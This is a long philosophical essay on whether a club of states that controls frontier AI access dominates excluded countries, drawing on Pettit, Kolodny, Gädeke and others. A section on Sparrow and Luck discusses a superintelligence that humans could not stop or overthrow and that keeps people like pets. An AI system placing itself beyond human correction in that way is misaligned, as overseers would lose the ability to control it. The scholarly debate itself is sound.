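The hardest case for the argument is a club that wants outsiders to do whatever they choose. Its leaders have no preference about whether the country imposes the tax, and they will pay it without complaint if it does.

Pettit's 2010 formula seems not to count this club as dominating the country, just as it fails to count the master who has no wishes about what his slave does. The club favours neither option, so its power cannot make a favoured option more likely. The result is the same if the club's wish is that the country do whatever the country itself decides, because the probability of that is 1 with or without the club's power, a difference of zero.

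This holds even if the ministers remain nervous and the chance that they decline is still 0.65. The club's power has then changed the decision, but not towards anything the club wants, and its leaders would probably regret the effect.

A defender of the 2010 account could reply that the club has control in reserve, because its power would make either dropping or imposing the tax more likely if the club came to want it. This is true, but it defines control by the club's ability to get whatever it might come to want, rather than by what it actually wants. That is very close to the definition Pettit adopted later.

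In the 2016 article, Pettit says that a party has arbitrary power over someone's choice to the extent that it can intentionally interfere in one of the options without that person's permission or control. This definition does not depend on what the party wants. A club with no preference about the tax could still withdraw its models tomorrow as a penalty for it, and the country could not prevent this. So the club dominates the country in this choice.

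The two accounts give these results for variations on the same invented case:

| Club and country | Chance of declining the tax, without and with the club | Alien control (2010) | Domination (2016) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Club wants no tax; ministers are nervous | 0.40, 0.65 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Club wants no tax but would never step in; ministers are brave | 0.40, 0.40 | 0 | Yes |
| Club has no preference; ministers are nervous | 0.40, 0.65 | None, read literally | Yes |
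| Club cannot interfere but gives honest advice | 0.40, 0.50 | None | No |

The accounts also differ on what makes domination greater or smaller. On the 2010 measure, it depends on how far the stronger party's power moves the decision its way, while on the 2016 definition it depends on how freely that party could interfere. If the club would lose half its foreign customers by retaliating against the tax, its power is less arbitrary on the 2016 definition, even if the ministers are too frightened to notice this and drop the tax anyway.

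The later definition better fits republicanism, because republicans built their theory around the example of slaves with easy-going masters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers sometimes reject a theory of domination simply because it fails to explain standard examples such as slavery and tyranny.

But the case of the brave ministers shows a drawback of the later definition. The club treats their country well, and the ministers are not afraid and decide about the tax just as they would have if the club had never existed. A critic may reasonably ask what the country has lost.

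A club with no preferences about what outsiders do is a useful test of the theory, but it's unlikely to exist in practice. A real club might not care about taxes but care a great deal about whether an outsider built its own frontier system or resold chips to a rival. It could sincerely announce that outsiders may do as they please within certain limits, and intend to act only against those who crossed them. Pettit would call that invigilation, and on both of his accounts it would be domination for choices near the limits. Amodei's proposed coalition, which would admit countries willing to meet its standards and try to contain repressive ones, plainly has preferences of this sort.

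### Is the likelihood of interference all that matters?

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer hold, roughly, that people are unfree in proportion to how likely others are to interfere with them, as do Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson in "Freedom from Fear". If there is a one in a thousand chance that the club would ever punish the tax, then on this view the country with brave ministers is almost as free to impose it as it would be if the club did not exist.

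*Being Free, Feeling Free* raises the issue with examples from ordinary life. In the United States and France, many young men from racial minorities live in fear that the police will arbitrarily arrest or even kill them. Many women in London avoid jogging at dusk because they fear sexual assault. The question is whether these people are unfree even if each of them is unlikely to be attacked. A likelihood theorist might answer that their fear is a serious misfortune that society should address, but that it does not make them much less free. On this view, the nervous finance minister is not much less free either, if the club is unlikely to interfere.

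The size of the loss matters as well as the odds. Suppose that the tax would bring in 200 million euros and that losing the club's models would cost the country 50 billion (these figures are also invented). If the chance of retaliation is one in a thousand, the expected loss is 50 million, and the country should impose the tax. If it is one in a hundred, the expected loss is 500 million, and the country would be sensible to drop the tax. So a likelihood theorist can explain, without a theory of domination, why a country might give way to a power that the club will almost certainly never use.

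Pettit's first reply is that, on the likelihood view, a country could make itself freer by ingratiating itself with the members, just as the slave could by flattering the master. It could vote with them at the United Nations, buy their weapons and drop the tax before anyone complained. Pettit also argues that non-domination is valuable partly because people who have it can pursue their own aims without monitoring how the powerful will react.

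The likelihood theorist can answer much of this by counting combinations of options. The obliging country can tax AI services or vote against the club, but it may not be able to do both and keep its access. Its good behaviour has not opened up that combination, so it is no freer than before. This answer works well against a touchy club, whose favour outsiders have to earn. But a club with no preference requires no flattery, so every combination is open, and Pettit needs an argument other than ingratiation to show that the country is unfree.

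Pettit's second reply is about robustness. He distinguishes goods that require only that things happen to be a certain way, such as pleasure, from goods that must survive changes in circumstances, such as freedom in a choice. If you enjoyed your dinner, you enjoyed it, whatever would have happened if the cook had taken a dislike to you. But you chose freely only if nobody would have interfered had you wanted something else, or had other people not wanted you to get your way. The well-meaning club meets the first of these conditions, since it would let the country tax or not tax, but it fails the second because nothing would protect the country if the club turned hostile.

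A likelihood theorist can accept that the club would be dangerous if it turned hostile, but still think this matters only to the extent that it is likely to do so. Pettit gives the same reply he gave Kolodny, that someone under another's actual power has a further reason for concern, however unlikely hostility is.

Two countries might each face a one in a thousand chance of interference this year. The first faces a well-meaning club that already has the means to interfere. The second faces no club now, but a hostile one might form during the year and use its power immediately. Pettit would say that only the first country is living under someone else's power, even though the risk is the same for both.

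That account makes the disagreement clear, but it probably won't change anyone's mind. A person who thinks the two countries are equally well off will agree that one of them has a powerful neighbour but deny that this matters by itself. Pettit can only appeal to examples, such as an employer who could sack a worker for her political views but lets her say what she likes at election time. Many people feel that something is wrong with her position even while the employer is being generous. Others will say that people feel this only because an employer's generosity may not last.

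Government attitudes also change, which brings the two sides closer together in practice. "Well-meaning" describes the officials currently in office. The American rule that capped chip exports country by country was dropped after the administration changed in 2025, and a club's policy towards outsiders might be dropped in the same way. Suppose the chance of serious interference is 5 per cent in any given year, allowing for elections and crises. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one such episode in ten years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. A government deciding whether to rebuild its health service around the club's models has to plan at least that far ahead. Someone who cared only about the likelihood of interference would then have good reason to want limits on the club. The philosophical dispute matters in practice mainly where the club's goodwill is reliable for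 decades, and it is hard to see how an outside country could know that it was.

### Unfreedom or inferiority?

Niko Kolodny thinks that republicans are right to object to masters but have misunderstood their own objection. In *Replies*, a response to his critics, he calls the concern with domination "an unstable amalgam" that includes a wish for insulation from invasion. In his view, the better complaint is about inferiority, because a master stands above you in a social hierarchy.

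As Pettit reports Kolodny's theory, one person can stand above another in three ways. She may have the power to interfere with him, more power than he has over third parties, or more regard from other people for no good reason. None of these is enough unless the inequality also registers with the people concerned, because the stronger party uses her power or welcomes having it, or because the weaker party submits to it, perhaps by feeling afraid, or grateful that she has left him alone. Kolodny objects only to inequalities that nothing "tempers", so one that is brief, limited to a few matters or easy to escape may be harmless.

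Kolodny thinks that only individual human beings can be inferior to one another, and that ranking a person below a collective body is a kind of category mistake. On this view, neither Brazil nor any individual Brazilian could be inferior to a club of states. But he also says that the state is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people", so citizens can complain that they are inferior to the officials who make its decisions. If this extends across borders, a nurse in Recife might complain that she is inferior to the handful of people in Washington who decide whether her hospital keeps its AI models.

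The nurse's complaint runs into some difficulty, however. Kolodny says that inferiority arises only within genuine relationships, and it is doubtful whether she has one with the American Commerce Secretary. If the hospital could switch to another supplier within a week, the inequality would also be easy to escape. Kolodny adds that officials do not count as superiors of the people they govern if they use their power only for impersonal reasons, apply their rules to themselves, and are accountable, and if everyone subject to them has an equal opportunity to influence them. A well-meaning club could meet the first condition. It could not offer the nurse equal influence without ceasing to exclude her, but Kolodny leaves open whether that condition is necessary.

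So a modest and public-spirited club might do fairly well by his standard without giving up any of its power. Pettit regards this as a major difference between the two ideals, and he illustrates it with Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. The law of the time gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If inferiority is the only problem, Pettit says, it would be enough for Torvald to be entirely well disposed towards her, and perhaps to regret his power. Nora could also end the inferiority herself by refusing to submit, and she might even deserve some blame if she doesn't try. On this reasoning, an excluded country's president could deal with the inferiority by speaking to the club as defiantly as Macron did in June, even though the country's hospitals would still depend on systems that a foreign government could switch off.

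(There is some tension here in the theory as Pettit presents it. If submission is enough for inferiority, then ministers who humbly thanked the club for their access would be inferior even to officials who found the thanks embarrassing. The officials could not put this right by good behaviour alone.)

Kolodny's view captures something that Pettit's leaves out. When Henna Virkkunen protested in June that Europe was "not a security risk", she was objecting at least partly to how the Americans had classified Europeans. A club could cause that kind of offence without being able to do Europe much harm, for instance by making visiting scientists from excluded countries use a separate entrance. It could also treat outsiders courteously while holding enormous power over them. Kolodny and Pettit both start from slavery, which is wrong in so many ways that it can support either theory. Someone can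 make both complaints, but they call for different remedies. Courtesy and a place in the discussions might satisfy people who object to inferiority. People who object to domination want the club to give up some of its power or give them some control over it.

### The same argument about machines

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses republican arguments to ask whether humans could be free alongside a superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than people at almost everything. He is concerned with the power of the system itself and does not discuss states or clubs. Many researchers who fear such a system hope to make it "friendly", so that it cares about human welfare. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that if people were lucky, the machines might keep them as pets. Sparrow replies that people kept this way would still be pets, even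 if their owners were kind.

Sparrow considers several ways in which a friendly system might avoid the charge of domination. It might interfere with people only when this was in their interests, but a benevolent dictator might do the same. It might consult people first and then efficiently carry out their decisions, as an executive does for a legislature. Sparrow takes this suggestion more seriously, but he argues that people must also be able to stop a government that fails to convince them, if necessary by overthrowing it. Researchers who worry about superintelligence generally assume that nobody could do that to a machine so much cleverer than its opponents. Even if the system were guaranteed never to want to harm people, it would still be able to harm them if it did want to.

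Sparrow expects people in this position to pander to the machine, as dogs do to their owners, and to struggle to make plans while worrying about how it will react. He concludes that if superintelligence is a real prospect, people should reconsider whether to do AI research at all. He allows that there might be circumstances in which humans should agree to become pets.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that this argument would also make God unwelcome. Luck borrows the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore perfectly good. Such a God could interfere in anyone's choices, and no human could control or remove him, so anyone who objects to every kind of domination has to hope that there is no God. People who would be glad if God existed must therefore reject one of Sparrow's premises. Luck also notes that Pettit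 once wondered whether only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain the kind of republic he recommends.

This is a good objection to the claim that nobody should ever want to be dominated, but a much weaker one to the claim that God, or a friendly machine, would dominate us, since one could accept that a perfect ruler would take away some of our freedom and still think the exchange worthwhile. The comparison also does little to defend a club of states. On Swinburne's account, God's goodness follows from his nature and cannot lapse, whereas a club's goodwill depends on who wins the next few elections in its member states, and excluded peoples cannot vote in them.

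Sparrow's conclusion does not apply directly to states either. He wants to prevent superintelligence because he doubts that anyone could limit it once it exists. But states have limited other powerful states before, and an excluded country might eventually catch up.

The most useful part of his paper for thinking about states is the difference between an agent that will not act against you and one that cannot. Sparrow considers a machine designed to be unable even to want to harm people. He thinks this might preserve human freedom, but he is unsure whether something with such fixed desires would be a genuine agent, and he worries that its fixed idea of our interests might be mistaken. Luck replies that most decent people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents.

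Voters can replace the people in a government, so nobody can guarantee that it will never want a particular thing. A limit on a club would therefore have to apply to what the club can do. For example, a country already running the club's model on its own computers could keep using it after the club changed its mind.

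## Can a group of states dominate as a group?

Unlike a slave's master, who is usually one person, a club has several members, who may agree about very little. Perhaps no member could do an excluded people much harm by itself, and the members have never discussed harming it together. A republican might say that they still dominate that people because they could join forces. But everyone lives among people who could join forces against them, so this answer threatens to make everyone unfree.

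### Three kind masters

Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that a group can dominate someone even when no member could do so alone. He imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could interfere with him together, though none could alone. In one version, the first master wants to interfere, but the other two are too kind to help. The slave clearly depends on those two, since either could expose him to interference by changing her mind. In another version, all three are kind. Two masters, rather than one, would now have to change their minds before they could interfere, but Simpson thinks the slave still does as he likes only with the masters' joint permission.

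He points out that the slave would still be wise to flatter his masters, which Pettit treats as a sign of unfreedom. The slave is also protected only by their good character, which Pettit does not count as protection. Simpson's real-life example is a Dalit, a member of the group once called "untouchable", who draws water from a well he shares with upper-caste villagers. Within living memory, such villagers lynched people for this. If they have all sincerely rejected caste, he can fill his bucket without worrying, but they could still attack him together, and only their consciences prevent it.

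The obvious reply is that domination holds between two wills, so some particular agent must be able to interfere. Kolodny has suggested, without endorsing it, a test that republicans might use. The test is whether interference would follow if one agent wanted to interfere and everyone else's wishes stayed the same. When all three masters are kind, interference would not follow, whichever one of them came to want it.

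Simpson says that Pettit cannot give this reply, because his theory depends on groups having powers that none of their members has. Pettit relies on the people, as a last resort, to restrain their government by resisting it, and no citizen can carry out a revolution alone. Simpson also gives the case of holidaymakers who could save a drowning swimmer by forming a human chain. They have the power to save him before they start forming it. So either merely possible groups have real powers, in which case they dominate everyone, or they don't, in which case the people cannot control the state and it dominates everyone.

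He concludes that freedom must depend partly on other people's civic virtue. If he is right, the main premise of the republican case against a well-meaning club fails, since the members' decency might be enough to leave outsiders free. His dilemma also applies internationally, because any alliance strong enough to restrain a club could also overpower a single country.

### When a possible coalition has a real power

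Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, reply that a possible team often has no power at all. A woman jogs through a park every evening, and any two of her neighbours are together strong enough to overpower her. Suppose two of them want to mug her, and each would willingly do it with the other. They still can't until both know that they share this wish, each knows that the other knows, and both see an obvious way to do it, such as a place to meet. In a healthy society they will probably never find out that they share the wish, because it is risky to ask a neighbour to join in a mugging.

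A "capable" team, by contrast, could act together if its members wished to. Lovett and Pettit describe a black customer entering a café in the American South in the early twentieth century. The white customers all know that if one of them tells her to leave, the rest will back him up. They dominate her even when nobody tells her to leave. Citizens of a healthy democracy are a capable team against a government that breaks the constitution, because protesters can count on support, but not against a random individual, because others would disapprove of anyone who tried to organise that.

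Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, use game theory to make the idea more exact. They define a group as able to stop someone from doing something if it meets two conditions. She would have to give way to the members' joint action, and the members would have to act jointly whenever each of them wanted to stop her and cared enough, which most groups would not do.

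Their model applies to two states that are the only sellers of advanced chips. In this invented example, each would gain 5 billion dollars if a certain country could not build frontier AI. Refusing to sell to that country costs each state 3 billion, and it works only if both refuse. If both do, each is 2 billion better off, but a state that refuses alone loses 3 billion. So each will do what it expects the other to do. Even if the gain were 500 billion, a state that expected the other to sell would have no reason to refuse. As long as each expects the other to sell, they do not dominate the country, even if both want to stop it.

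Joint refusal may be harder than this suggests, since a state that kept selling could take the other's customers. But quite ordinary arrangements could enable the two sellers to act together, such as a shared list of barred customers or a way to check each other's shipments.

Both replies have drawbacks. Lovett and Pettit admit that the three kind masters might be able to form a team very easily, which would give the slave good reason to fear them. But they insist that the masters do not dominate him until they can act together, and that he fears the probability that they will become able to. The eyeball test therefore cannot detect domination on its own. Lovett and Pettit compare it to checking whether a child's measles spots have gone, which shows that she has recovered only if you already know that she had measles. So a slave can have good reason to flatter his masters without being dominated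 by them, which is hard to reconcile with how Pettit uses flattery elsewhere. On this view, several states that could agree on an embargo over a weekend might not dominate its target until they had done so.

On Ingham and Lovett's account, freedom depends partly on what people believe about one another. If the villagers all believe that everyone has rejected caste, they have no real power over the Dalit, because a villager who secretly returned to it would expect to be the only one. If they all believe that villagers generally uphold caste, they dominate him, even if each of them has privately rejected it.

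Ingham and Lovett also set aside preferences so odd that nobody would behave differently if everyone knew that they could be ruled out. Your flatmate might be so keen to keep you at home that he would go to prison for it, but nobody plans for that. This stops the theory from making everyone unfree. It has an awkward consequence for AI, though. Suppose Europeans had taken American models so much for granted in May 2026 that a guarantee of continued access would have changed nothing they did. Then the American power to withdraw those models would have counted as sufficiently constrained until shortly before the Commerce Department used it. (Some Europeans had been warning of a kill switch for years, so the supposition is probably false.)

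Moen (2023), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, concludes that republican freedom may be possible, but that its requirement of protection is too vague for anyone to be sure. This verdict is fair for the general dispute but matters less for states, because they are few, they have embassies, and they routinely sound each other out about actions such as embargoes. Governments can therefore meet Lovett and Pettit's conditions far more easily than strangers in a park can. A republican can accept that groups of states are often capable teams without accepting that everyone's neighbours are too.

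### What makes a group an agent

Consumers who boycott a firm are a team with a shared purpose. They can hurt the firm's sales, but they have no joint view about anything else. Lovett and Pettit say that such a team dominates only in the choices its shared purpose covers. A group agent, such as a company or a state, can use its power for purposes that nobody had in mind when it was formed.

Christian List and Pettit developed the standard account of what a group needs to be an agent. Its members must have organised themselves so that the group keeps reasonably coherent purposes over time, forms reasonably reliable common judgements about the facts, and coordinates their efforts to act on both. The practical sign is that others can talk to the group and deal with it as they could with a person whose views are consistent.

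A voting rule is not enough to guarantee that a club of states behaves as one agent. Suppose a club of three states agrees to supply its best model to any country that needs it and can keep it secure. When a country applies, the first member thinks it meets both conditions, the second thinks it needs the model but can't secure it, and the third thinks it can secure the model but doesn't need it. A majority therefore finds that each condition is met, but a majority also votes to refuse. The applicant cannot use reasons to change the club's decision, because the club as a whole has already accepted every reason for supplying the model. To behave as one agent, the club needs a further rule, such as voting only on the two conditions and supplying the model if a majority finds that each is met.

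### A chartered club

A club with a charter, a council and a consistent way of deciding would be a group agent, and Pettit accepts that such an agent can dominate. The club's decision rule would determine whether individual members also dominated outsiders.

Suppose the club has five members, and in any given year each has a 10 per cent chance of wanting to cut off a particular country. (These figures are invented too, and they assume that the members make up their minds independently, which states rarely do in a crisis.)

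| Votes needed to cut a country off | Can one member do it alone? | Can one member prevent it alone? | Chance in a given year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | No | 41% |
| Three | Only if exactly two others already want it | Only if exactly two others want it | 0.9% |
| Five | No | Yes | 0.001% |

If one vote is enough for the club to act, each of its five members dominates outsiders, and so does the club as a whole. If all five must agree, no member can harm outsiders alone, and one member's refusal is enough to protect them. Anyone who measured freedom by the likelihood of interference would see a very large difference between these rules. Pettit would presumably say that the club dominates outsiders whichever of these rules it uses, since only its own members can stop it.

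Requiring every member to approve each sale has the same effect as the one-vote rule, because any member can refuse. A charter also does not necessarily remove the powers that members hold separately. In June, a single government department was enough to cut off supplies. Unless the charter forbids members to do this on their own, outsiders are subject to the power of each member as well as that of the club.

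A charter thus creates a possible dominator that did not exist before, but it also creates a body that rules can bind. It can set how many votes a cut-off needs, how much notice the country must get and which officials must give reasons. An excluded people can then complain that the club has broken its own rules, whereas nobody can hold suppliers to an unwritten understanding.

### Two rivals with an incident channel

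The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but this does not make them a group agent. They share only a few purposes, such as avoiding accidents, and have no procedure for forming joint judgements. If they are a team at all, their shared purpose is to give warnings about incidents. They do not dominate anyone as a pair, though each may dominate the countries that depend on it.

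This could change without either of them becoming friendlier. Regular talks teach officials what the other side wants and give them somewhere to work out a plan, the two things that Lovett and Pettit say a merely potential team lacks. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), a comment piece in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, calls the arrangement a "duopoly's switchboard" and warns that a dialogue about stability could grow into an attempt to set rules for everyone else. It also notes that the two powers still disagree about open-source models, data governance, regulation and whether export controls are legitimate. They are far from having a joint will on those subjects.

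### A loose coalition of suppliers

Suppose three friendly states, with no charter or council, sell what a country needs to build or run frontier AI. It matters a great deal whether they sell the same thing or different things.

If three states sell a country similar chips, it loses its supply only if all three refuse to sell. No state can cut it off alone unless the other two have already refused. The three dominate the country together if they have become a group that can coordinate a refusal, and otherwise nobody dominates it. But if one state sells the chips, another the memory and the third the machines for making both, and the country can't get any of these elsewhere, each state can stop the country's AI project alone. Each therefore dominates the country without needing to coordinate with the others.

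Ingham and Lovett's example of a competitive market is useful for thinking about suppliers of similar goods. A monopolist can dominate its customers, but when there are many sellers, no firm expects the others to join it in refusing to sell to a customer it dislikes. Laws against price-fixing help prevent firms from coordinating in this way. No comparable law stops states from agreeing on whom to refuse. Groupings such as Pax Silica could make such agreements easier, even though their stated purpose is to protect supply chains.

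Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, would ask a further question, about where the power comes from. A mugger points a gun at you in a park at dusk. Lovett and Pettit say that he dominates you while he has you at his mercy. Gädeke thinks this leads to a dilemma. If he dominates you only once he points the gun, domination is no longer distinct from interference. If carrying the gun is enough, he dominates every potential victim in the park, including a man sunbathing on the grass who has no idea that he is there. (Pettit would narrow this to the people the mugger has noticed, but Gädeke doesn't think that resolves the dilemma.)

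She solves this by requiring that domination rest on social structures, meaning laws or shared norms that lastingly strengthen some people and weaken others. Traditional marriage law gave a husband such power over his wife every day, whereas a mugger may just have been lucky once. The requirement also excludes most of Simpson's coalitions, since strangers who could gang up on you usually have no such structure behind them. Its drawback is that someone held at gunpoint may not be dominated at all.

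If Gädeke is right, a spy agency that happens to find a flaw in a foreign hospital's software is like the mugger until the hospital fixes it. The power behind June's order was different because it rested on standing export law and the world's long reliance on American companies. Suppliers who agreed on one embargo in a panic would be closer to the mugger, while suppliers with a permanent licensing system would be closer to the husband. Her distinction is less helpful for a technical lead that might last two years, which is more than an opportunity but hardly a settled structure.

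Sometimes there may be no dominating agent. Buckinx, Trejo-Mathys and Waligore say in *Domination and Global Political Justice* that people can be dominated across borders through the overlapping and perhaps unintended effects of many agents' actions. Gädeke likewise recognises a "systemic" domination that goes beyond anyone's relation to a particular dominator. A small country might be unable to get chips because every supplier serves larger customers first, export licences take a year in each of three capitals, and its best engineers have emigrated. This could happen without any government deciding on it, and no government could reverse it alone.

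Lovett and Pettit say that structures dominate only in a derived sense, by helping some agent to dominate. On their view, this country is badly off and could easily come to be dominated, but nobody dominates it yet. That seems the better description, because it reserves the complaint of domination for cases where someone could interfere at will and still lets the country complain of unfairness.

### A choice of patron, or two masters?

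If Washington withdraws its models, a country might turn to Beijing. According to the Tribune's piece, competition between the two for markets may limit collusion and give countries like India some leverage. Republican theorists can accept this up to a point. Ingham and Lovett consider an employer who threatens to sack a worker unless she dresses as he likes. In a perfectly competitive labour market she would go elsewhere, so he would not bother making the threat, and he does not dominate her. Real workers find it hard to leave, which gives their employers some power over them.

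Leaving might be very slow and expensive for a country. Suppose that moving its hospitals from American to Chinese models would take eight months and cost 2 billion euros. American officials could then impose any penalty smaller than that, and the country would still lose less by staying. Being able to switch to Chinese models would protect it only against larger penalties.

A second patron is also no use if it has already refused. Once Beijing has turned a country down, Washington is its only possible supplier and can dominate it just as a monopolist would. The two might refuse for separate reasons. Neither has much interest in a third country building its own frontier AI, for example, so a country that wanted to build one might gain little from their rivalry, even if they never discussed it. And a patron may penalise a country for dealing with the other side, which gives the patron control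 over the country's choice to switch.

Rivalry between states protects a country even less against powers that don't depend on refusing to supply it. A country is better off with two willing sellers than one, but a second state that can break into its power grid adds another potential intruder. One of these states might offer protection against the other, but then Pettit's objection to living at the mercy of a protector would apply again.

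So rivalry can free outsiders from domination in some choices and leave them dominated by both rivals in others. It helps most when a country can switch sides easily and the rivals want different things, and it helps only while both want that country's business. India's huge market gives it considerable bargaining power. A small country with little to offer either side would have to keep watching both rivals and adjusting to their changing wishes.

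## Which peoples can complain, and does their freedom include building frontier AI?

Suppose a general rules a country of 20 million people. He took power in a coup, jails his opponents and holds no elections. A club of democracies refuses to sell him chips, and his country's hospitals use the club's models under contracts that the club can cancel at any time. The club clearly has unchecked power over what this state can do. But Pettit objects to the domination of states only because of its effect on their citizens, and these citizens don't control their state. So it isn't obvious that the club has reduced anyone's freedom.

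Cases like this might be common. Amodei's proposed coalition would start with democracies and try to contain repressive regimes, so many of the states it excluded most firmly would resemble the general's state. If nobody in such countries can complain, the republican case against the club mainly concerns excluded democracies.

### Pettit's restriction to representative states

Pettit holds that every people has a claim against domination by outsiders, whatever kind of state it has, but that a state has such a claim only if it is effective and representative. An effective state can provide basic services. A state is representative if its people can control it through means such as elections and contestation.

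*The Domination of States* (Gädeke 2016) brings together Pettit's reasons for treating representative and oppressive states differently. Protecting a state that speaks for its people protects those people, but protecting an oppressive state may help it hurt them. Pettit says it would be "madness" to treat the external freedom of an oppressive state as an ideal, since this could license murder on a huge scale. He would even applaud some uses of dominating control over illegitimate states.

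Some states that aren't democracies might also qualify. Pettit allows that a state without democratic procedures may still represent its people in a weaker, "indicative" sense, if it is effective and doesn't oppress them. This means roughly that its decisions match what the people would want, although they can't make it respond to them. A benign, well-run monarchy might therefore qualify, while the general's government would not.

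On this account, the general cannot complain about the club, but his people can. It is less clear who could complain on their behalf. Exiles and opposition leaders may claim to speak for the country, but they, like the general, have not been elected.

The club might try to meet the people's claim by bypassing the general, for example by selling to hospitals but not to ministries. This is close to what Pettit recommends for peoples whose states fail them. He says other states should help the people directly, with the aim of restoring their state, and that several should do so together so that the people doesn't come to depend on a single benefactor. But if the club can switch off a hospital's diagnostic system whenever it likes, it has power over the patients, whether or not their state represents them. Gädeke calls the domination of individuals across borders "transnational" and reserves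 "international" for the domination of states. Even a strict reader of Pettit can accept that the patients have a transnational complaint.

### What a people loses when outsiders dominate its dictator

Gädeke thinks Pettit is wrong about which peoples can complain of domination. She argues, largely from Pettit's own theory of groups, that anyone who dominates a state also dominates its people as a people, even when the state is a dictatorship.

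Her argument starts with what it means to dominate a group. An orchestra can choose to play Mahler's fifth symphony and a state can choose to introduce free health care, but no individual can do either alone. Someone who could stop the orchestra at will would dominate the musicians in what they do together, even if he had no power over what each of them did at home. So people can be dominated as members of a group without being dominated as individuals. They lose collective choices, they cannot rely on their collective plans, and other groups need not take what they say seriously.

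It remains to show that people under a dictator belong to such a group. Pettit and List treat a dictatorship as a degenerate case, perhaps only an extension of the dictator's own agency. But Pettit says elsewhere that the members of a group agent may be largely passive, involved in its decisions only to the extent of "needing to be pacified". The general's subjects might qualify as members by that standard, since he has to worry about riots.

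One objection is that most people cannot leave their state, whereas members of a club or company who dislike its decisions usually can, which gives them some control over it. Gädeke grants that people in an unrepresentative state may therefore lack even minimal control over what it does. But they still have what she calls constitutive power, the ability to bring the state's institutions under their control and so become a people that acts through its state. Pettit himself says that such a population is at least potentially a collective people.

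Gädeke imagines a small country, A, ruled by a brutal dictator and at the mercy of a much stronger neighbour, B. Young guerrillas overthrow the dictator and set out to build a free state, but soon find that they can build it only in ways that B approves of or doesn't care about. B's power over the dictator had also been power over the people, because it limited what they could replace him with.

Her argument works well for AI. Suppose the general falls and voters elect a government that wants to tax foreign AI companies and stay neutral between Washington and Beijing. It inherits his hospitals, which still run on models that the club can withdraw. After ten years without advanced chips, the country also lacks engineers and data centres. The club may welcome the revolution, but the new government can carry out its programme only if the club tolerates it.

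The argument does not cover every power over a dictator, though. If foreign banks could freeze only the general's personal accounts, they would have power over him without limiting what his people could do after he had gone. Whether the club dominates the people therefore depends on whether its power would outlast the regime. A power to withhold chips or withdraw models normally would. A ban that ended automatically once an independent body had certified free elections would constrain the people less, but the club would still have set the conditions for lifting it, and the people would not get back the ten years they had lost.

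### Can the benefits justify it?

Pettit could accept all this and still think that dominating the general is worthwhile. He treats the domination of a corporate body as an evil that other considerations can outweigh, and dominating the general might reduce domination inside the country. For instance, a general without advanced chips may be less able to monitor everyone's messages. Laborde and Ronzoni, whose theory of the free state is discussed below, also allow exceptions for failed states and oppressive regimes, where breaching a state's basic non-domination may be necessary to minimise domination overall.

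Gädeke replies that an oppressive state may still do some things on its people's behalf, such as enforcing contracts and keeping the currency stable, so an outsider cannot neatly separate the regime from the people. She also argues that outside pressure can strengthen the local elites who oppress everyone else, as critics say happened when foreign donors insisted on little more than elections. These are good reasons for caution, but they are partly empirical and may be weak in a particular case.

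She also asks who decides whether the benefits are large enough. If the club decides alone, even for excellent reasons, it is already exercising the unchecked power it is trying to justify.

Gädeke's most important reply is that domination is a continuing relationship in which one party could interfere with another in many ways and for many reasons, whereas interference is a single event, such as refusing a country a particular shipment of chips. A good reason for refusing the shipment therefore doesn't justify the club in holding unchecked power over that country for twenty years. Gädeke allows outsiders to interfere with a dictatorship if common institutions, with every state as a member, authorise and control what they do.

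This seems right about the difference between interference and domination, but it does not quite settle the matter. The common institutions may not exist when they are needed, and the club might then have to choose between acting alone and doing nothing. Whether preventing a catastrophe could outweigh domination is a further question. Universal membership also gives the general a seat. Gädeke sees this danger and wants international bodies to hear from citizens as well as governments, for example through small panels that reflect the wider population, but the general would probably try to choose the panel's members.

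Pettit and Gädeke are closer in practice than this suggests. Pettit sees advantages in treating some unrepresentative states as legitimate. They might come under pressure to practise at home the principles they had endorsed abroad, and their citizens could appeal to international bodies. But because he includes these states for pragmatic reasons, other states could exclude them again once including them stopped being useful. Gädeke thinks this discretion is a form of domination.

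### The free state, and domination by firms

In *What is a Free State?*, Miriam Ronzoni and Cécile Laborde focus more on how globalisation undermines the freedom of states in general than on sorting states into two kinds. They argue that globalisation has created new kinds of unchecked power that both states and non-state bodies can use over other states, and so over those states' citizens. In *How Should Republicans Conceive of Solidarity Beyond Borders?*, Ronzoni (2024) explains why formal independence is not enough. A country may hold regular elections while outsiders effectively make its most important decisions. Its government then worries more about how it looks to foreign investors than about representing its voters.

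Firms can do this without giving orders. A company that employs 10,000 people in a country might move elsewhere if the government raised labour standards. Ministers who expect this may be intimidated, in Pettit's sense, into leaving the standards as they are. The state then fails to protect its workers from their employers, so the company's power over the state also gives it power over individuals. Ronzoni notes that states with stronger labour protections face the same pressure and may dismantle those protections to keep the jobs.

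A frontier AI company could have similar power over a country that relied on its models. In April 2026 Anthropic, not a government, chose which organisations would receive its early Mythos model. Such a company could hint to a health ministry that it would not offer its best system in a country with strict rules on patient data. A club of states might prevent its companies from doing this, or it might allow it and share in the profits. An excluded people could therefore have separate complaints against the club and the company, and the complaint against the company would remain even if the club gave up its own power to cut the country off.

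The general's people don't yet have a free state because of him, and the club's power is a further obstacle to achieving one. Laborde and Ronzoni's exception for oppressive regimes implies that even his state has some claim to non-domination, since otherwise there would be no claim to breach. This places them between Pettit, who gives such a state no claim of its own, and Gädeke, who doesn't accept the exception.

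Ronzoni's remedy is for different peoples to govern together where they affect one another's freedom but otherwise remain separate, rather than form a world state. She borrows the term "demoicracy", from the Greek for "peoples". It would need much stronger international institutions than leaving countries alone would, perhaps including some active limits on global markets.

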